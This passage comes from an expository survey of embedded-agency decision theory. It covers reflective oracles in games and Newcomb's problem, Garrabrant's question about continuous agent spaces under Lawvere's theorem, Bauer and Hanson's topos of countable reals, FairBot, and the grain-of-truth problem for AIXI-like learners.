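If o is above 1/2, the oracle's answer makes Even play heads, so e = 1. Odd's program then returns 1 with probability 0, so the oracle's answer makes Odd play tails, and o = 0. If o is below 1/2, Even plays tails, Odd plays heads, and o = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so o must be 1/2, and a similar argument gives e = 1/2. Both players can therefore predict each other's probabilities correctly, although neither can predict a particular move. Neither program tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

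The oracle must answer a repeated question independently each time. If it always gave the same answer, Odd could ask Even's question, learn Even's move and play the opposite.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any game where each player chooses between two actions with one call to the oracle. The agents do so because the oracle recommends an action only if it is a best response to what the other players do. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

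The agents treat an opponent as part of W, like everything else in the environment, whereas classical game theory has to list the players separately. The paper's discussion of related work likens the result to Joyce and Gibbard's idea of self-ratification, which requires an action to remain the best one after the agent learns that it is taking that action. Playing heads fails this test if the opponent can foresee it, but tossing a coin passes.

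In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Two copies of this agent therefore defect against each other, even though two copies of a program such as FairBot cooperate.

### Newcomb's problem with an oracle

In this version of Newcomb's problem, both the choice and the prediction are answers to the agent's question. Action 0 is taking one box, and action 1 is taking both.

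```
def world():
    choice = O(E, 0.5)
    prediction = O(E, 0.5)
    return 1000 * choice + 1000000 * (1 - prediction)
```

The agents described so far follow CDT, so W(a) replaces the choice with a and leaves the prediction unchanged. The oracle therefore always answers 1. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, as did the earlier agent that replaced only one of the two calls.

The agent takes both boxes because of its world model W, not because of the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues require W to agree with the real world only about the action the agent actually takes. If W replaced both the choice and the prediction with a, the agent would take one box, get $1,000,000 and find that W was accurate about its choice. The CDT model is also accurate about the choice it leads to, so the agent can't tell which model to use by checking it against what happens, and someone has to supply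 the model.

### Masking the oracle's answer

Jessica Taylor tried to replace this model with one closer to UDT. In Taylor's variant, the agent imagines a "masked" oracle, which gives the same answers as the real one except to a single question. The agent masks its own question, (E, 0.5), and simulates the world twice, first with the answer fixed at 1 and then with it fixed at 0. E compares the two results, and the agent takes the better action.

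The mask changes the choice and the prediction together. The world pays $1,000 with the answer fixed at 1 and $1,000,000 with it fixed at 0, so the agent takes one box. The agent also cooperates with itself in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 10. Under the mask, each player gets −9 if both defect and 0 if both cooperate.

The masked oracle need not be reflective, however, and this can produce odd results. Suppose the predictor asks about the agent's whole program, A, instead of repeating the agent's question:

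`prediction = O(A, 0.5)`

A returns the oracle's answer to its own question, so a reflective oracle that changed this answer would also have to change its answer about A. The mask changes only the first, so in the simulation where the agent takes one box, the oracle's answer about A stays the same. The agent therefore treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes. Similarly, it won't cooperate with a slightly different program that always makes the same choice. Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, calls the formalism unsatisfactory because the agent acts as though its decision determined only the actions of exact copies.

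This failure is much like the one in which an agent replaces calls to itself but doesn't recognise a rewritten copy. Here the predictor can cause the failure just by asking about A instead of E, without rewriting the agent.

A natural repair is to imagine another reflective oracle that gives the desired answer and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original, so that all the consequences of the changed answer follow. But such an oracle may not exist. If E always returns 1, for example, no reflective oracle can answer 0 to (E, 0.5). Taylor wondered whether E could be written so that a suitable oracle always exists, and compared this to the problem that the chicken rule is supposed to solve.

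### Learning from random choices

A later construction keeps the oracle's answers unchanged and gets its counterfactuals from exploration. In a small fraction ε of cases, a random action replaces the agent's choice, so the agent can estimate each action's payoff from the cases in which it occurs. The agent also receives an accurate prior, meaning the probability, before any observations, of everything that might happen. These probabilities depend on how the agent uses them, and the reflective oracle makes this circular dependence consistent.

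The agent's observation reveals whether chance will override its choice. If the agent learns that it won't be overridden and works out what it will choose, every other action has probability zero. Calculating the expected utility conditional on one of those actions again leads to 0/0.

The agent therefore uses its observation only to infer the state of the world. It then discards any information about whether a random choice will override its own, and calculates the utility of each action in that state. Every action still has nonzero probability at this point, because it might have been picked at random.

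But the agent doesn't know which observations belong to the same state. Suppose there is $10 on the left in one state and on the right in the other. An agent that sees the money on the left should learn what going right pays from the random cases in which the money was also on the left. If it matches the observations wrongly, it may use cases from the other state and expect $10 for going right. To avoid this, the agent considers every possible matching, works out how much it would earn on average with each, and adopts the best.

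The agent provably gets as much utility as any agent could, given that its choices are sometimes overridden at random. Its estimates for the actions it takes are also usually accurate. With ε = 1/10,000, at least 99% of the estimates made when its choice isn't overridden are off by less than 4% of the maximum utility.

This agent compares cases that can occur, whereas Taylor's agent may consider a world where the oracle is wrong about it. But the method works only in problems where chance sometimes overrides the agent without changing anything else that matters. In Troll Bridge, a troll may punish the agent for crossing at random, so the framework can't represent that problem. If the framework were extended to do so, the agent would avoid crossing. The construction also doesn't determine what happens in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent.

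### Conditioning on an action that never happens

An EDT agent doesn't need a causal model, since it judges each action by how well things go when it takes it. With an ordinary reflective oracle, however, it can get stuck taking the $5 in the $5-and-$10 problem, because its estimate for an action it never takes can be anything.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that this is extremely unstable, because if the agent had even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the $10, its estimate for that action would be exactly $10. The post therefore introduces an oracle for conditional questions, such as "if the agent takes the $10, is its chance of winning above p?" The oracle answers questions about events that never happen by using a sequence of approximations in which every possible pattern of answers has some positive probability. As the approximations approach the actual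 oracle, taking the $10 always yields $10, so the agent takes it.

This approach later turned out to have a serious flaw in problems with several steps. Suppose the first part of an agent can take 0 or pass control to a second part, which can take 1/2 or 1. The second part should obviously take 1. But in the approximations, the first part may be more likely to take 0 when the second part would take 1. Taking 1 is then evidence that the first part takes 0, so the second part takes 1/2 instead. The first part never takes 0, but the possibility still affects the second part's choice.

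*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers an EDT agent that uses a reflective oracle and learns about its own actions along with everything else. If the agent reads its own source code, it presumably becomes certain of what it will do. But it never assigns any finite history a probability of exactly zero, so it never has to divide by zero. Wyeth leaves open what happens when the probability of an action gets extremely close to zero. The post also contained a theorem about when such an agent is nearly optimal, which Wyeth has since marked as broken.

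### Which oracle?

The liar machine has only one consistent answer, but other programs have several. Suppose M returns O(M, 0.5), so its output is the oracle's answer. The oracle is reflective whether it always answers 1, always answers 0, or answers 1 half the time.

The same is true of games with several equilibria. Suppose Adam and Eve each choose one of two cafés and care only about choosing the same one. In equilibrium, they both go to the first, both go to the second, or each choose at random. Each equilibrium has its own reflective oracles, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which equilibrium is played. Adam and Eve can therefore run the same programs in all three cases, yet meet every time with some oracles and only half the time with others.

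The oracle's choice on the borderline can also affect a program that doesn't ask about itself. In *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, one player tosses a fair coin and the other asks whether heads is more than 50% likely. A program that asks this question up to twice can behave as follows:

| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Move 1 (yes, yes) | Move 2 (yes, no) | Move 3 (no) |
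|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 79% | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An equal mixture of the first and last rows would be 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces this, because giving move 1 a probability of 62.5% forces the other two to be 16.6% and 20.9%. So the mixtures that Kakutani's theorem requires exist for the oracle's individual answers, but not always for the resulting behaviour. This makes it harder to start with a desirable outcome of a game and find an oracle that leads to it.

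*Cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing an oracle that is good for the players. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Any shared probability c is consistent. With the payoffs used for the program games, each player averages $(1 + 2c), so both would like the oracle to select c = 1.

If the oracle has to consider every program, it can't just choose an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else, because for every program with a goal, there is another with the opposite goal. For example, a jailer who wants both prisoners to defect would be worse off if they cooperated. A cooperative oracle therefore considers only the players whose programs the computation involves. The jailer's payoff depends on the prisoners, but their programs never query the oracle about the jailer, so the oracle ignores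 the jailer when it selects their outcome.

The method can only choose among consistent outcomes. If the first prisoner copies the second's probability of cooperating, and the second copies the first's but subtracts one percentage point whenever possible, the only consistent probability is zero, so both defect whichever oracle they use. The post also calls its test for involvement clunky. That test checks whether one program queries the oracle about another.

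Alternatively, the agents themselves can avoid bad outcomes. *Reflective oracles and superationality* describes an agent that asks how both players are likely to act. If a small change would help both, the agent slightly increases its chance of making its part of that change. Any prediction that leaves such a change available is therefore slightly wrong, so it can't be a fixed point. Two such agents always end up where no small change would help both.

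A program that always defects can exploit an agent that follows this rule, because both would gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The agent moves towards cooperation while the other program keeps defecting, and the process stops only when the agent almost always cooperates. The post fixes this by making the agent fall back on a safe strategy whenever it expects less than it could guarantee for itself.

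Agents that make only small improvements can also fail to reach the best outcome. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, while a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. If each hunts stag with probability s, the average payoff is 4s² + 3(1 − s). This falls from 3 at s = 0 to about 2.44 at s = 3/8 and then rises, so two agents that start by hunting hare may keep doing so. An agent can be written to keep increasing s while the average falls, but this makes it vulnerable to a player who only hunts hare. At s = 3/4, it averages 0.75 against that player, instead of the 3 it would get by hunting hare.

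### Oracles with limited time

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. As with the coin-flipping gate for software updates, a second program could compute which answer the first is more likely to give about the second, and then return the opposite.

A real reflective oracle avoids this because programs can only sample its answers. If the liar machine queries the oracle 1,001 times and returns the opposite of the majority, the oracle can still toss a fair coin each time. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, although it can never compute how close it is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents that learn.

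*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a reflective oracle that a program can compute, because it only has to be right about programs that stop within a time limit. The obvious design, which includes the limit in each question, lets a program quickly query the oracle about another program that runs for much longer, since writing "1,000,000" takes only seven digits.

Suppose a program simulates a long calculation for n steps. If the calculation hasn't finished, the program asks the oracle about a copy of itself with a limit of 2ⁿ steps. Starting from 10 steps, the next two limits are 1,024 and a 309-digit number. A chain of such questions eventually covers any calculation that stops, so the time limit doesn't restrict what information the oracle needs.

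The post fixes this by setting one limit at the start for the whole chain. Every program must keep its running time and the length of its questions within this limit, and if one doesn't, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many questions are short enough to ask, so the programs and the oracle's answers, which depend on each other, have a finite equilibrium.

Even with this restriction, the oracle can help with long calculations that need little memory, by passing them along a chain of programs. The post compares this to people who each do a little work on a sheet of paper and hand it on. Together, the programs can finish a calculation that takes far more steps than any one of them could carry out.

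The oracle can also determine whether a puzzle has an easily checked solution. A program guesses a solution by tossing coins and returns 1 if the guess is right. If a guess takes 20 coin tosses, the chance of success is either 0 or at least 1 in 1,048,576. One question with a threshold between these numbers shows whether any solution exists, without finding it.

A reader of the post thought the existence proof wasn't rigorous but expected it to work, and found the argument about memory unclear. The reader also wanted an upper limit on what these oracles can do, which the post doesn't give. To use such an oracle in a game, players would need computers far more complex than the game itself, and those computers would spend nearly all their time working out the oracle's answers.

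## A space of agents in which every agent can be an input

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, so Scott Garrabrant asked whether agents could read each other freely without one, provided their behaviour varies continuously with what they read.

### Garrabrant's question

Garrabrant (2018), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, first posted in 2017, imagines a set X of agents. Each agent reads one agent, which may be itself, and then takes one of two actions, possibly at random. Let h(x, y) be the probability that agent x takes the first action after reading agent y. The policy of x is the list of these probabilities, one for each y.

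Garrabrant wants X to meet two conditions:

- h is continuous, so a small change in either agent makes only a small change in the probability.
- Every continuous policy belongs to some agent. That is, for every continuous function f from X to [0,1], there is an agent a with h(a, y) = f(y) for all y.

X has to be a topological space, which is a set with enough structure to define continuity. [0,1]^X denotes the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. The question is whether some X has a continuous surjection X → [0,1]^X, meaning a continuous map that reaches every policy.

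Counting alone doesn't rule out giving every continuous policy to some agent. Suppose the agents are the numbers in [0,1]. A continuous function is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are exactly as many continuous policies as agents. The difficulty is in assigning the policies to agents continuously.

### Lawvere's theorem

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, published in 1969, gives the general form of the diagonal argument. Suppose that agents return elements of some set B, and that every permitted policy belongs to some agent. Then every permitted function g from B to B has a fixed point. The proof takes three steps:

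1. Consider the policy "find out what x returns after reading itself, and apply g", which returns g(h(x, x)) for each x.
2. Some agent a has this policy, so h(a, x) = g(h(x, x)) for every x.
3. Let a read itself. Then h(a, a) = g(h(a, a)), so h(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

If agents can return only 0 or 1, the function g that swaps the two has no fixed point, so no such space exists. Any space of these agents lacks an agent that, given any agent as input, returns the opposite of what that agent returns when given itself. Higuchi shows that if all functions count as policies, continuous or not, every policy can belong to some agent only when there is just one possible output.

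For probabilities, the swap becomes g(p) = 1 − p, which has the fixed point 1/2. An agent with the policy 1 − h(x, x) would therefore take each action half the time after reading itself. Every continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1] has a fixed point, by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, so Lawvere's theorem never produces a contradiction here.

| Agents return | A function with no fixed point | Does Lawvere's theorem rule out X? |
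|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | swap 0 and 1 | yes |
| A direction on a compass | a quarter turn | yes |
| A probability | none | no |

Garrabrant uses the compass, or any other circle, to test proposed solutions. If a construction of X would work equally well for a circle, it must contain a mistake.

A suitable X would also connect two families of theorems. Garrabrant traces Gödel's theorem, Löb's theorem and quines to Lawvere's theorem, while the existence of Nash equilibria and reflective oracles depends on Brouwer's theorem and its relatives. If X existed, the three steps above would prove Brouwer's theorem in one dimension.

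### Near misses

Continuity limits what the agents can do. A reader in the discussion of *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* gave Matching Pennies as an example. Even should play tails if Odd plays heads with probability 0.49, but heads if that probability is 0.51. Suppose X contains a continuous path of agents whose fixed probability of heads rises from 0.49 to 0.51. No continuous policy can give the best reply to all of them, although a policy can come close by switching steeply from tails to heads around 0.5.

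Approximating every policy is much easier than matching every policy exactly. Suppose the agents are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are countably many policies that use rational probabilities and return 0 for all but finitely many inputs, so we can assign each one to an agent. Then for any policy, any finite set of inputs and any margin of error, some agent's policy is within that margin on those inputs. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives a similar example for the circle, where exact matching is impossible. Lawvere's theorem therefore requires exact matches, at least when each agent reads itself.

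Exact matching is possible for some other kinds of output. Higuchi describes a space whose elements are sets of natural numbers, where every permitted function from the space to itself corresponds to some element. When the input to a permitted function gains members, the output can gain members but can't lose any. This rules out the contrary function, which swaps members and non-members.

Readers of Garrabrant's post pointed out that a space like this would answer the question if it contained a continuous copy of [0,1] and had a continuous map onto that copy that left the copy unchanged. The space of sets has no such map. In its topology, any open set that contains the empty set contains every set in the space, so a continuous map to [0,1] must give every set the same value.

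### Similar policies, different agents

Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0,1]^X. Each policy would then belong to exactly one agent, and similar policies would belong to similar agents. Sam Eisenstat proved that no such homeomorphism exists.

With a homeomorphism between agents and policies, Lawvere's proof would give a continuous way to choose fixed points. A function g determines the policy g(h(x, x)), which determines its agent a, which determines the fixed point h(a, a). Each step is continuous, so a small change in g would change the chosen fixed point only slightly.

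No rule for choosing fixed points can be continuous in this way. For example, suppose one function lowers every probability by 0.01, stopping at 0, and another raises every probability by 0.01, stopping at 1. The two functions never differ by more than 0.02, but the first has its only fixed point at 0 and the second at 1. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number brings the functions closer together, but their fixed points stay at 0 and 1.

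The corresponding agents have almost the same policy. After reading any agent, one takes the first action slightly less often than that agent does after reading itself, and the other takes it slightly more often. But when each reads itself, the former never takes that action and the latter always does. Since h is continuous, these two agents can't be close together in X. The argument doesn't rule out a space in which very different agents have similar policies, so Garrabrant weakened the question to ask only for a surjection.

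### Agents with limited precision

David Simmons pointed out a different obstacle in a comment on Garrabrant's post, and Alex Mennen wrote up the proofs. The proofs start with spaces in which we can measure the distance between agents. A function on such a space is uniformly continuous if, for any precision we want in the output, a single level of precision in the input is enough everywhere. Mennen points out that a policy must have this property if an agent can compute it to any desired precision with an amount of effort that doesn't depend on the input.

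Simmons proved that if h is uniformly continuous, some uniformly continuous policy belongs to no agent. Suppose the agents are the numbers in [0,1], and h(x, y) never changes by more than ten times the change in y. Then no agent has the policy that returns 20y, capped at 1, because it is too steep. An h that can change faster with y might include this policy, but it would leave out a steeper one.

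The general proof uses pairs of agents that get closer and closer together. Simmons chooses them so that every agent's responses to the two members of a pair differ by less than 1/2 for the first pair, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. He then builds a policy whose responses differ by more than these amounts. Such pairs exist unless all the agents are at least some fixed distance apart. In that case, every policy is uniformly continuous, and by Cantor's theorem there are more policies than agents.

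The result extends to ordinary continuity if X is a locally compact Polish space. In a Polish space, we can measure distances so that no limit points are missing, and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to all the others. The space is locally compact if every point has a compact region around it, meaning a region where every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the region. The line, the plane and the set of infinite strings of bits are examples. Simmons changes the distances in X so that every closed and bounded region is compact. Continuous functions are uniformly continuous on compact regions, so the earlier proof applies. The result also rules out Stuart Armstrong's proposal to build X from countably many open intervals, which he later withdrew.

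Mennen regards Polish spaces as a natural setting for computable agents, but the theorem rules out all of them except those that aren't locally compact, such as infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. For those, it isn't clear that the policies form a suitable space.

Simmons then considered agents that need only simple policies. Suppose each agent is an infinite string of bits, and we want every yes/no policy that depends only on the first n bits of the other agent. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such policies, so specifying one takes 2ⁿ bits, which is 1,024 when n = 10 and more than a million when n = 20. Simmons concluded that building such agents isn't feasible. An agent that reads 10 bits of another agent also sees very little of what determines the other's policy.

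### McCallum's proof

In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) argues that no topological space has the properties Garrabrant asked for. McCallum had earlier announced one that did, but Mennen found a problem with it.

McCallum's argument relies on Lawvere's proof being constructive, meaning that it finds a fixed point of g by explicit steps. Suppose a suitable X exists. McCallum takes a limited collection of real numbers that contains enough information to describe a version of X, and that contains everything computable from its members. Lawvere's proof should then find a fixed point within the collection for every continuous function that the collection describes. But McCallum claims that the collection describes a continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1] with no fixed point in the collection, which would be a contradiction.

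The proof has received little public scrutiny. McCallum announced the result in the discussion of *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. Mennen corrected a side claim about ordinals there, but nobody assessed the main theorem. Higuchi's survey reports the theorem without reproducing its proof.

The last step seems wrong, because no such function exists in one dimension. Let f be a continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1] that the collection describes. If f has a rational fixed point, the collection contains it. If not, f(1/2) differs from 1/2, and we can tell which is larger by computing f(1/2) precisely enough. If f(1/2) is larger, f has a fixed point between 1/2 and 1, and otherwise it has one between 0 and 1/2. By repeatedly halving the interval this way, we can compute a fixed point from f, so the collection contains it.

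This method fails in two dimensions. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2026) cites a result of Orevkov's which implies that, in a world where everything is computable, some continuous function from a square to itself moves every point. McCallum's proof therefore doesn't work as written for probabilities. Its conclusion may still be true, but the question appears to be open.

McCallum also suggests using two notions of closeness, one for agents as readers and one for agents as inputs. Each agent is an uncountably long string of bits. To compute its output to a given precision, a policy may use only finitely many bits of the agent it reads. But an agent's own policy can depend on any countable initial part of its string. A continuous policy depends on only countably many bits of its input, so a countable string can describe it, and some agent has that policy.

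These agents may be unable to respond to each other's behaviour. What x does after reading itself can depend on infinitely many of x's bits, so the policy "do what x does after reading itself" may not be continuous in the required sense. McCallum adds a technical condition to make Lawvere's proof work, but the argument for it seems to fail Garrabrant's circle test. McCallum's only assumption that excludes the circle is that the space is contractible, meaning it can be shrunk continuously to a point, and McCallum writes that the proof makes no essential use of this assumption. If so, the same proof would show that a quarter turn of the circle has a fixed point, even though a quarter turn moves every point.

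McCallum concedes that this space may be too large for practical use and sketches smaller versions. In one, every policy computable in polynomial time belongs to some agent, but the agents can't all be computable in polynomial time themselves.

### An answer using reflective oracles

Eisenstat answered Garrabrant's question in spirit by replacing continuity with computability. The agents are all the programs that can consult a given reflective oracle, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A policy gives a probability for each number, and it is computable if some program that always stops takes any number as input and returns 1 with the probability for that number. The task is to find a single computable rule that assigns a policy to every program and assigns every computable policy to at least one program.

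Without the oracle, the diagonal argument makes this impossible, even for programs that return only 0 or 1 and never toss coins.

With the oracle, the rule can work out what program i does on input n by repeatedly halving the range for the probability that i returns 1. It tosses a coin after each answer. Suppose the probability is 0.3:

1. The rule asks whether the probability is above 1/2. The answer is no, so it returns 0 if the coin lands heads, and otherwise continues.
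2. It asks whether the probability is above 1/4. The answer is yes, so it returns 1 on heads, and otherwise continues.
3. It asks whether the probability is above 3/8. The answer is no, so it returns 0 on heads, and otherwise continues.

By this point the rule has returned 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 5/8. If it continues this way, its total probability of returning 1 is exactly 0.3. Each coin toss has an even chance of ending the process, so the rule needs two questions on average. The rule also assigns a policy to programs that never stop, because the oracle answers questions about them too.

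The limits on continuous agents don't apply to this answer. For example, an agent can always give a best reply in Matching Pennies, because the oracle's answer can jump as the opponent's probability of heads crosses 50%.

Eisenstat also used this rule and Lawvere's argument to derive Brouwer's theorem. As Eisenstat noted, the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

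### A universe with countably many real numbers

Another way to change the rules is to use a different logic. Bauer and Hanson construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own versions of sets and logic. Their topos lacks the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. It also lacks countable choice, which lets mathematicians make an infinite sequence of choices without giving a rule for them. Inside this universe, the natural numbers map onto the real numbers, so the real numbers are countable. The natural numbers also map onto the set of all infinite sequences of numbers in [0,1].

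Bauer and Hanson write about real numbers, and the application to agents is an inference from their result. If the agents are the natural numbers, a policy is a sequence in [0,1] that lists the probabilities for agent 0, agent 1 and so on, and in this universe every policy belongs to some agent. Bauer and Hanson derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's there, much as Garrabrant had hoped to do. Yes/no policies still can't all belong to agents, because Cantor's proof for sequences of 0s and 1s doesn't need excluded middle or countable choice.

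Cantor's 1874 proof that no list contains every real number starts with the interval [0,1] and shrinks it to avoid each number on the list in turn. If the first number is above 2/5, we can keep the left fifth of the interval, and if it is below 3/5, we can keep the right fifth. We then divide the remaining interval in the same way to avoid the second number, and so on. The intervals shrink to a single point that isn't on the list.

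When a number lies between the two marks, either fifth will do, so we need a way to choose. We can use excluded middle to keep the left fifth whenever that is allowed and the right otherwise, or use countable choice to pick one each time without a rule.

A program can choose too, by computing the number precisely enough to confirm that one of the two options is allowed. But its choice may depend on how the number is written. In binary, 1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…, and the program might keep the left fifth for the first expansion and the right fifth for the second. It would then produce different missing numbers for the same list.

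In *Topology in the topos of countable reals* (2026), Bauer and Hanson describe two simpler ways to try to make the real numbers countable, both of which fail. The first is a universe in which everything is computable. There are only countably many computable real numbers, but no program can list them all, so they are still uncountable inside that universe. The second adds an oracle that lists every real number computable with its help. But countable choice holds in every universe of this kind, so Cantor's proof works there.

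The logician Joseph Miller had found a sequence that avoids the problem. Let μ be a sequence of numbers in [0,1]. A program computes x from μ if it arrives at x whichever binary digits we use to write the numbers in μ. Miller proved that μ can be chosen so that, for every n, if program n computes a number x in [0,1] from μ, then μ(n) = x. Therefore, no program can compute from μ a number in [0,1] that is missing from μ.

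For example, suppose program n reads the digits of μ(n) and swaps the 0s and 1s, which gives 1 − μ(n). Then μ(n) = 1 − μ(n), so μ(n) = 1/2.

Suppose program n reads only the first binary digit of μ(n), and returns 0 if it is 1 and 1 if it is 0. If μ(n) were above 1/2, the program would return 0, so μ(n) would have to be 0. If μ(n) were below 1/2, it would have to be 1. So μ(n) is 1/2 again. Since 1/2 can be written in binary in two ways, the program returns 0 for one and 1 for the other, so it doesn't compute any number from μ. In such cases, Miller's construction requires only that μ(n) lie between the lowest and highest results, as 1/2 does.

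A generalisation of Kakutani's theorem implies that μ exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, μ involves no randomness, but the result in borderline cases depends on the choice of digits.

Bauer and Hanson build their universe from procedures that work whichever digits represent μ. Some familiar reasoning fails there. We can't always assume that two real numbers are either equal or different, although one is always at least as large as the other. No function from the real numbers to the real numbers has a jump, but Bauer and Hanson leave open whether all such functions are continuous.

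### A FairBot that always matches its opponent

Garrabrant also asked a stronger question about the prisoner's dilemma. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects, so it doesn't match every opponent. *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a "true" FairBot that does. This FairBot is an agent F with h(F, x) = h(x, F) for every agent x, where h(x, y) is the probability that x cooperates with y.

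A space in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent may not contain the FairBot F. For any agent a, the space contains an agent b that treats each opponent x as x treats a. To be a FairBot, b would have to treat x as x treats b.

Garrabrant therefore asks for a stronger property. The map from agents to their actual policies is ubiquitous if, for every continuous rule that assigns a policy to each agent, at least one agent already has the policy the rule assigns to it. This implies the original property, because a rule can assign the same policy to every agent.

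To get FairBot, let the rule assign to each agent b the policy "treat x as x treats b". Some agent F has the policy that the rule assigns to F, so F treats every x as x treats F. Garrabrant notes that FairBot may not need the full strength of this property.

The stronger property holds for programs with a reflective oracle. Kleene's theorem lets a program refer to its own number, so it can work out which policy a computable rule assigns to it and follow that policy. Garrabrant thought that reflective oracles might already provide every benefit of such a space except simplicity.

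It also appears to hold in Bauer and Hanson's universe, though this is again an inference. A rule that assigns a policy to each agent is a table of probabilities with one row per agent, which we can rearrange into a single sequence. The natural numbers map onto all such sequences there, so we can number the rules. Now give agent n the policy that rule n assigns to agent n. If k is one of a rule's numbers, then agent k has the policy that the rule assigns to it.

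The same property implies that there is an UnfairBot, which cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as the opponent defects against it. Suppose FairBot cooperates with UnfairBot with probability p, and UnfairBot cooperates with FairBot with probability q. Then p = q and q = 1 − p, so both probabilities are 1/2. In Garrabrant's version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so each player's average payoff is 1/2. If the agents could only cooperate or defect with certainty, the two equations would have no solution, as in Matching Pennies.

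Two copies of FairBot can match each other at any probability of cooperating, so if they consult a reflective oracle, the outcome again depends on which one.

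## Learning agents whose environment contains or simulates them

The agents in earlier sections mostly start with a description of their problem, such as the text of a world program or an opponent. A learning agent has to learn what kind of world it is in by acting and observing the results. The usual guarantees for such agents assume that the true world is among the possibilities they consider, but this assumption easily fails when the world contains another agent of the same kind.

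### AIXI

AIXI is an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. At each step, it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses include every environment that a program can simulate. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so a 100-bit environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. AIXI revises these weights by Bayes' rule after each percept. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

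If the true environment has a starting weight of w, AIXI's combined prediction gives every sequence of percepts at least w times its true probability. AIXI's total prediction loss is therefore at most proportional to log(1/w), however long it runs. In base 2, this logarithm is 10 for a weight of 1/1,024 and about 20 for a weight of one in a million.

But no program can carry out all of AIXI's calculations. Simulating a world that contains a second AIXI would require working out the second one's actions, so no program can do that either. Although AIXI considers every computable opponent, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

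### The grain-of-truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever, each playing a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. They showed that if each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who give positive probability to every strategy in the set.

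Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies that contains the best response to a player using one of them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, strategy t cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to use one of these strategies does best by cooperating until the other is likely to defect soon and then defecting for good, which is also a strategy in the set. But if we add tit for tat, the best response is no longer in the set.

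Adding Adam's best response to the strategies Eve considers doesn't solve the problem, because it changes her beliefs and so may change her own best response. If it does, Adam has to add her new strategy, which may change his best response again. A solution has to be a fixed point, a set of strategies that already contains the best responses of players who consider the strategies in it.

### A solution that a program can approximate

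Leike and colleagues use as environments all programs that can toss coins and consult a given reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Some of these programs may never return a percept, and the oracle's answers divide the probability of that happening among the possible percepts.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that a program can compute how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. The agent's prior must give every environment some weight, and a program must be able to approximate these weights from below. Under these conditions, a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy for the agent, so the set of environments includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

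The proof first shows that a program with the oracle can produce the agent's combined prediction, which is therefore itself one of the environments. It then shows that such a program can act optimally in any of these environments by asking the oracle to compare its actions.

Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate the oracle's answers more and more closely, but without a bound on the remaining error. The program numbers all possible questions to the oracle. At stage k, it tries out answers to the first k questions, each a probability in steps of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether their behaviour contradicts the answers.

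If the answers pass this test, the program refines them slightly and adds the next question. If no refinement passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many options, and at least one reflective oracle exists, so the program revises its choice at each stage only finitely many times. Its answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle.

### When the agents don't know the game

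A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules or that another player exists. The first agent wins when the coins match, and keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads, so it wins only a third of the time. It could win two-thirds of the time by always playing tails, but it starts out nearly certain that any change in its routine would reduce its reward to zero forever, so it never tries. The first agent has a similar belief and never discovers that playing heads every time would win every round.

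Both agents give some weight to the true environment and act optimally on their beliefs, but they never approach a Nash equilibrium because neither gathers the evidence that would correct its mistake.

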